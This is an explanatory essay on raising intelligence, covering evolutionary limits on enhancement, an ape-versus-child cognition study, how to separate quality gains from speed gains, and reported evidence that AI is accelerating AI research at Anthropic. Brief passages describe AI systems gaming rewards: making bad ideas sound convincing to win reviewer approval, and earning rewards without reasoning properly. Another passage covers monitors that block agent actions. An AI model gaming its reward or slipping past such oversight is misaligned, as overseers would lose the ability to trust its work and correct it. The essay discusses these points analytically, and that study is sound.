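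People can also want things that evolution doesn't favour, and contraception is the clearest case. An easy way to switch off reproduction would have made people much less likely to pass on their genes, which helps explain why people had to invent one. Greater mathematical ability is a harder case, because it isn't enough to say that people value it more than natural selection favoured it. Someone also has to identify how the change would have reduced reproduction, and decide that this drawback is acceptable. It might make people so absorbed in mathematics that they had fewer children, or it might cause seizures. If nobody can think of a plausible drawback, Bostrom and Sandberg advise more caution, since the real one could be serious.

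Finally, evolution cannot make some improvements. No mutation could let the body make iodine, for example, because iodine is a chemical element. Natural selection can also get stuck at a local peak, as it may have done with the appendix. Losing the appendix might have helped our ancestors, who had no surgeons to treat appendicitis. A surgeon can remove the organ all at once, but evolution would have had to shrink it gradually, and people with slightly smaller ones would have died more often because a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected.

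The weakness of the challenge is that plausible stories about life on the savannah are easy to invent and very hard to test. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that several incompatible stories may fit the same trait, and they recommend the challenge as an aid to clinical trials, not a replacement for them. It also applies only to changes in a brain that evolution has already refined, so it is no objection to a machine that works differently or uses as much power as a small town.

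### How humans came to surpass apes

People differ mostly in how well a shared design turned out, but humans and apes differ in the design itself. Their last common ancestor lived about 6 million years ago, and human brains are now roughly three times as large as those of great apes. Researchers disagree about which evolutionary change mattered most.

One view is that people gained a capacity that apes lack. The linguist Noam Chomsky, for example, has argued that a small genetic change let people combine ideas into larger and larger structures, which made language possible. According to *Primate Cognition* (Seed and Tomasello, 2010), other primates already have the most basic mental skills that people use to deal with the physical and social world. This is some evidence against the idea that people gained many new capacities, but one important addition could still have made the difference.

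The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain. She estimated the number of neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what she would expect in a primate brain of that size.

A third view is that people owe most of their advantage to learning from one another. A child doesn't have to invent numbers or discover how to make fire, because other people pass that knowledge on. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. On their account, children have special skills for communicating, copying and understanding what others intend, and they use these skills to build their other abilities.

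Herrmann and colleagues tested this by comparing 105 German children, about two and a half years old, with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. The children could talk but were years away from school. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or judging which of two amounts was larger, and the other six were social.

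If people are simply more intelligent in general, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. If the cultural hypothesis is right, they should have been ahead mainly on the social ones. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
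| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. They did better than both ape species on five of the six social tasks.

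The tie is less secure than it looks because it depends heavily on the stick task, which each child or ape tried only once. Without that task, the same averaging method gives the children 73 per cent on the physical tasks and the chimpanzees 67. Lucky guesses may also have hidden a gap, since they were possible on 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. On a task where a guess is right half the time, scores of 85 and 61 per cent would mean that the children knew the answer 70 per cent of the time and the chimpanzees 22.

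The social gap is much larger and doesn't disappear with a similar check. Leaving out the task of learning from a demonstration reduces the gap from 38 points to about 20. So roughly half of it comes from learning by watching, the skill that matters most to the cultural hypothesis.

The apes may have been at a disadvantage because people designed and ran the tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using these social tasks found no sign that apes performed differently with a person than with another ape. The children were also shyer than the apes in a separate test of temperament, so ease with the situation doesn't seem to explain their lead.

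A harder problem is that the children also did better than both apes on the three causality tasks that didn't require a tool. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, whether those are other people's intentions or the thing rattling inside a cup. That would support the view that people gained a new capacity.

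The experiment is good evidence against the idea that young children are ahead of apes by the same amount in everything. It is much weaker evidence about why adults are so far ahead. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while a child of two and a half still has years of brain growth and teaching to come, so the full advantage of the enlarged brain might appear only later.

### What a designer could learn from this

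If a new capacity made the difference, designers should look for what their systems lack, because enlarging those systems would not supply it. Finding it could bring a sudden jump in progress. Grace doubts that such jumps are common. She told a reader that she knew of only about five, in any field, equal to 15 years or more of ordinary progress.

If the human brain is an enlarged primate brain, designers should make their systems larger, but they should find a design that makes good use of the extra size before spending heavily on it. By Herculano-Houzel's calculations, a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human one would weigh about 35 kilograms, because rodents' neurons get bigger as their brains do. Similarly, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale.

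If humans owe most of their abilities to cultural learning, much of what looks like one person's intelligence is methods that other people worked out. Designers should then improve how a system learns from others and what it has to learn from. Language models already train on a large share of what people have written, so they may already have much of this benefit. To go further, they would have to discover new methods, as scientists do, and a large group of systems that share discoveries might contribute more than a single brilliant system.

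The three views are also hard to separate, because each change may have needed the others. A brain may have to be large to learn a culture, and a large brain, which uses a great deal of energy, may be worth having only when there is a lot to learn. Even the cultural hypothesis assumes that children have an inborn skill for learning from others, which is itself a kind of new capacity. Brains grew, language appeared and culture accumulated in a single line of descent, and nobody can rerun that history with one of them missing. AI developers can come closer to a proper experiment, since they can change a network's design, size or training material while keeping the other two the same.

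## What a programme to improve quality would need

Suppose a developer changes a network's design, keeps its size and training material the same, and sees its test scores rise. The new network may think better, or it may only do the same thinking faster. A programme that can't tell which has happened could spend years making its systems faster while believing it was making them smarter.

### A measure that speed alone cannot raise

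Imagine a trial with three systems: an old one, the same one running on hardware ten times faster, and one with a better design on the original hardware. Each attempts a large set of unseen problems four times, with a different time limit per problem each time. The figures are invented:

| Minutes per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 20% | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| Old system, ten times faster | 30% | 38% | 40% | 40% |
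| Better design | 30% | 45% | 58% | 66% |

A tester who used only a one-minute limit couldn't tell the two new systems apart, because both score 30 per cent. A tester who saw only the last column would know that the better design was 26 points ahead of the old system, but not that the old system had levelled off, and might suspect that more speed would close the gap.

Comparing the whole curves shows whether a design is better or only faster. The faster system's scores are the old system's scores moved one column to the left, because it does in one minute what the old one does in ten. No speed-up of the old system reproduces the better design's scores. A tenfold speed-up would match the first column but give 38 per cent in the second, where the better design scores 45. A hundredfold speed-up would give 38 per cent in the first column, which is too high, and would never exceed 40.

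Counting calculations instead of minutes would remove the advantage of faster hardware, and the second row would become the same as the first. But a programmer might find a way to do the same thinking with a tenth of the calculations, which would move the curve just as faster hardware does. The tester therefore needs several budgets, whether they are in minutes or calculations. This makes testing slow, since the longest runs take 90 per cent of the total time, and a developer in a hurry would leave those runs out.

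Time saved can be a misleading measure of how much AI helps research, because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. If a researcher uses AI to make 50 charts in an hour, the time saved may be counted as a week even if nobody needed the charts. A survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked people separately how much AI tools increased the value of their work and how much time the tools saved.

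### Gains that lead to further gains

A programme that only repaired faults, such as iodine deficiency, would end once there were no faults left. To keep improving quality, a programme needs a method in which one improvement helps produce the next, or at least leaves room for it.

It takes time to find out whether a method has this property. Suppose an index of ability has been rising by 15 points a year, and then developers adopt a new way of working. Here are three things that might happen:

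| | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump of 15 points, then the old pace | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| The pace doubles once | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The pace doubles every year | 30 | 60 | 120 |

After one year the totals are identical. Only the last row shows a feedback loop, in which better systems keep speeding up work on their successors.

Based on their work with small, controlled models, Zhang and colleagues suggest training a model on problems that it fails at the first attempt but sometimes solves when given many. As the model improves, developers would retest it on harder problems and train it on those it now sometimes solves. Each round of training would then build on the last, as long as somebody keeps finding harder problems whose answers can be checked.

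### Judging work that exceeds its judges

A programme to improve quality needs a way to tell good work from bad without relying on a smarter teacher, because a programme that relied on one would stop at the level of the best existing mind.

Software can check programs and proofs, but LeCun points out in an interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*) that for most other kinds of output a person has to say which answer was good.

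A reviewer's mistakes matter more when good work is rare. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 research ideas, of which 10 are good. A reviewer who accepts nine in ten of the good ideas and one in twenty of the bad ones will accept 9 good ideas and about 50 bad ones. Training the system on the reviewer's approval would encourage it to make bad ideas sound more convincing. If the reviewer then accepted one in ten of the bad ideas, only 9 of the 108 accepted ideas would be good.

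A proof checker hardly ever accepts a false proof, so people can use one to check proofs by a mathematician far more skilled than they are. But it checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement it was given. It can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving, or whether the formal statement means what people intended.

Software tests are weaker than proofs. In 2025 METR had an AI agent do a small set of real programming tasks. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed human review. A test only catches the faults its writer thought of, and working code can still be badly organised or hard for others to maintain. Checking each step of an answer helps. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding correct steps made their models less likely to earn a reward without reasoning properly. But this requires knowing what a correct step looks like, which was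 possible here because the researchers had generated the problems themselves.

AI research has an advantage over most research here, because developers can test a new training method without understanding it. They can train a model with it and see whether the model solves more problems. This works well when the problems have clear answers. If the aim is a model that gives better advice about a country's economy, developers still have to rely on reviewers or wait years for the results.

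A programme can at least measure how good its reviewers are by mixing work with known faults into what they review and counting how many faults they catch. This would show which reviewers to trust on ordinary mistakes. It would be a less reliable guide to whether they can catch the mistakes of a system smarter than they are, since those may be of a kind nobody thought to plant.

### Unfamiliar tasks, fair controls and enough experiments

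People who practised the dual n-back became very good at it, but that didn't show they had become more intelligent. A programme that tested its systems only on the kind of problem they trained on could make the same mistake at much greater expense, so some of its tests have to be unlike anything in the training. These tests also have to stay secret, because developers who have seen a test can adjust their methods to it without meaning to, and it gradually becomes familiar.

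New models usually come with new ideas and more compute at once, so the programme also needs controls that separate the two. The simplest way is to try all four combinations. These scores are invented:

| | Small training run | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40% | 50% |
| New method | 43% | 60% |

A company that went straight from the old method in a small run to the new method in a large one would gain 20 points and might credit the new method with all of them. The full table shows that more compute alone adds 10 points, the new method alone adds 3, and combining them adds another 7. A company that tried the new method only in a small run would see just the 3-point gain and might drop the method.

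Zhang and colleagues used a control of this kind when they tested an extra stage of training, before reinforcement learning, on problems near the limit of a model's ability. They kept the total compute the same by taking the compute for this stage out of the reinforcement learning. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems, a difference that extra compute can't explain.

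The result of a single comparison may still be luck, because two training runs with the same method can give different scores when the networks start from different random numbers. If scores vary by 2 points from run to run (one standard deviation), a developer needs about four runs of each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 4 points, and about 63 of each to detect a gain of 1 point. Most improvements are small, so a programme that can do only one large run a year will miss nearly all of them.

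### World models, experience and program synthesis

Three well-known researchers have proposed routes to smarter machines, and the large AI companies are pursuing a fourth by getting AI to do the research. All four have an answer to the problem of the missing teacher:

| Programme | What tells the system that it has succeeded | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's world models | Its predictions come true | It can predict well by ignoring what is hard to predict |
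| Sutton's learning from experience | Its actions have good results | Important results can take years |
| Chollet's program synthesis | A program it writes reproduces the examples | Many problems don't come with exact examples |
| Automated AI research | A model trained in the new way scores higher | The scores mostly cover tasks with clear answers |

A world model, in LeCun's sense, predicts how an action would change a situation. A system with a good one can predict the results of several courses of action and choose the one that achieves its goal, even in a situation it has never encountered. LeCun objects to systems that try to predict every detail, such as each pixel in the next frame of a video, because most details are unpredictable. His alternative, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), learns a simplified description of the scene and predicts only that.

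He uses an example from astronomy to show what a simplified description can do. Some planets seem at times to move backwards across the sky, and it is hard to find rules for when this happens. Once people think of the Earth as a planet going round the Sun like the others, they should expect the backward motion whenever one planet overtakes another. This is a gain in quality, like noticing that the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be grouped into pairs with equal sums.

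But a system that learns its own descriptions may describe every scene in the same way, which makes its predictions always right and completely useless. LeCun calls this "collapse" and considers preventing it the main difficulty. Accurate prediction therefore isn't enough to show that a world model is good, and testers have to use the model for a task. LeCun and colleagues at Meta did this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot video. It could control robot arms in two laboratories it had not trained in, picking up objects and putting them down elsewhere. This was a fair test in unfamiliar settings, though the task was very modest by human standards.

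LeCun also argues that language models can't get much further. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* reports his paper's claim that their errors "diverge exponentially with prediction length". If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and only a 0.004 per cent chance of completing 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Reasoning models often do, and GPT-6 Astra's checked proofs of open problems each took about 15 hours. A better way to settle the argument would be to train a JEPA system and a conventional one on the same videos with the same compute, then compare their whole performance curves on new planning tasks.

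Sutton wants systems to learn from what happens when they act. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, argue that learning from human writing is approaching its limits. Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work. It produced 100 million more by practising against a proof checker, so it didn't need a teacher who knew the answers.

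Outside mathematics, "Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests rewards based on measurements of the world, such as heart rate for a fitness adviser or exam results for a language tutor. These are less reliable than a proof checker, because a tutor could raise exam results by teaching only what is in the exam. Experience also arrives slowly when it can't be simulated, so a system that designed school curricula might get one useful result every few years. The programme has already gone beyond human examples where results are quick and exact, but it is much less clear how it would do so in other fields.

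Chollet, who defined intelligence in terms of learning efficiently from few examples, started a company called Ndea in 2025 to work on program synthesis. Such a system looks for a short program that turns each example's input into its output, then runs that program on new inputs. The difficulty is the number of possible programs, since 50 basic operations can be combined into about 16 billion programs of six steps. Chollet plans to have a neural network suggest promising operations. If it narrows the choice to five at each step, only 15,625 programs remain.

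He also wants the system to save useful pieces of program in a library for later. Suppose the six steps consist of two three-step routines that the system found earlier and saved. It now has 52 items to choose from and needs only two, so there are 2,704 possibilities even without help from the network. This is the clearest example in any of the programmes of one gain making the next easier. But with 10,000 routines in the library, there would be 100 million ways to choose two, so the system also has to judge which routines are worth keeping.

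Running a program shows at once whether it fits the examples, but several programs may fit. After 2, 4, 8, the next number could be 16, if each number is double the last, or 14, if the gaps grow by 2. Choosing the shortest program is a sensible rule, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Many problems, such as how to negotiate a contract, also have no exact examples for a program to reproduce. Language models have done very well on the kind of puzzle that Chollet designed to show their limits, so it is not yet clear that program synthesis is the better method even for those puzzles.

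### AI doing AI research

The large companies have the most compute and by far the most evidence, though they control most of what the public can see of that evidence. OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

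Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its model Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached this level for 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It had not reached AL5 in any area.

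The striking rise in the index means that Claude is doing more of the work, not that the work is better. If Claude took over every task in the company and did each exactly as a person would have, the index would go up but the research would be no better. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

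How much AI speeds up progress is a separate matter. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace, so that the company makes two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. METR spent the next eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

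*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes findings that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with much less confidence.

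In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after both papers came out, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on the models it expected to have and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The day before it told investors this, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

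The doubling is less certain than the confidence interval suggests, because the result depends on choices that the interval leaves out. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Anthropic's index, gives a speed-up of 1.86 times if the faster period starts with Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it starts with the next model, Opus 4.6. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

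Outsiders can't do much to check the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would be commercially damaging and could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may well be a good reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important claim, that AI caused the acceleration. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* had already complained that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

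Even if the pace really has doubled, the evidence covers only about a year, and over that time a single jump, a pace that doubles once and a pace that keeps doubling can look alike. Anthropic had suggested in its reports that there was a single jump, produced by one exceptional model, Mythos Preview. This now looks less likely, because the unreleased models continue the steeper trend instead of returning to the old pace, but they can't yet show whether the pace will increase again. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

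Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI was making them faster when it was making their tasks take 19 per cent longer. But the employees' figure and the lower one could both be right. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go about twice as fast.

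The rest of what such a programme would need now seems to be mostly human attention. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's AI agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people to respond. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code has become the slow step. Having AI do the reviewing too would remove the delay, but people would no longer be there to notice bad work.

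This evidence is stronger for speed than for quality. The finished models think better in the sense that they solve more problems, but the research that produced them may be what people would have done anyway, finished sooner because AI wrote the code. METR was told that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports the view that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. If so, people are still supplying most of the important ideas, and Bostrom's suggestion that speed can lead indirectly to quality fits fairly well.

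A trial like the invented one could show whether AI has begun to supply better ideas. A company could give one team AI help and a month to improve a training method, and give similar teams without AI one month, three months and ten months, all with the same compute for experiments. If the teams without AI caught up after three months, AI would be saving time. If they levelled off below the team with AI, it would be contributing ideas that people weren't finding. The trial would need several teams in each group, because one lucky idea could decide the result. No company has published a trial like this.

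### Conditions for going on

Faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it starts helping to build the next, so a programme also needs conditions it must meet before it continues training. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has tied its threshold for doubled progress to stronger protection against theft and to monitoring all activity in its AI development. In August 2026, about 30,000 of Anthropic's agents were working at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, while a second system passed about 50 cases a week to people.
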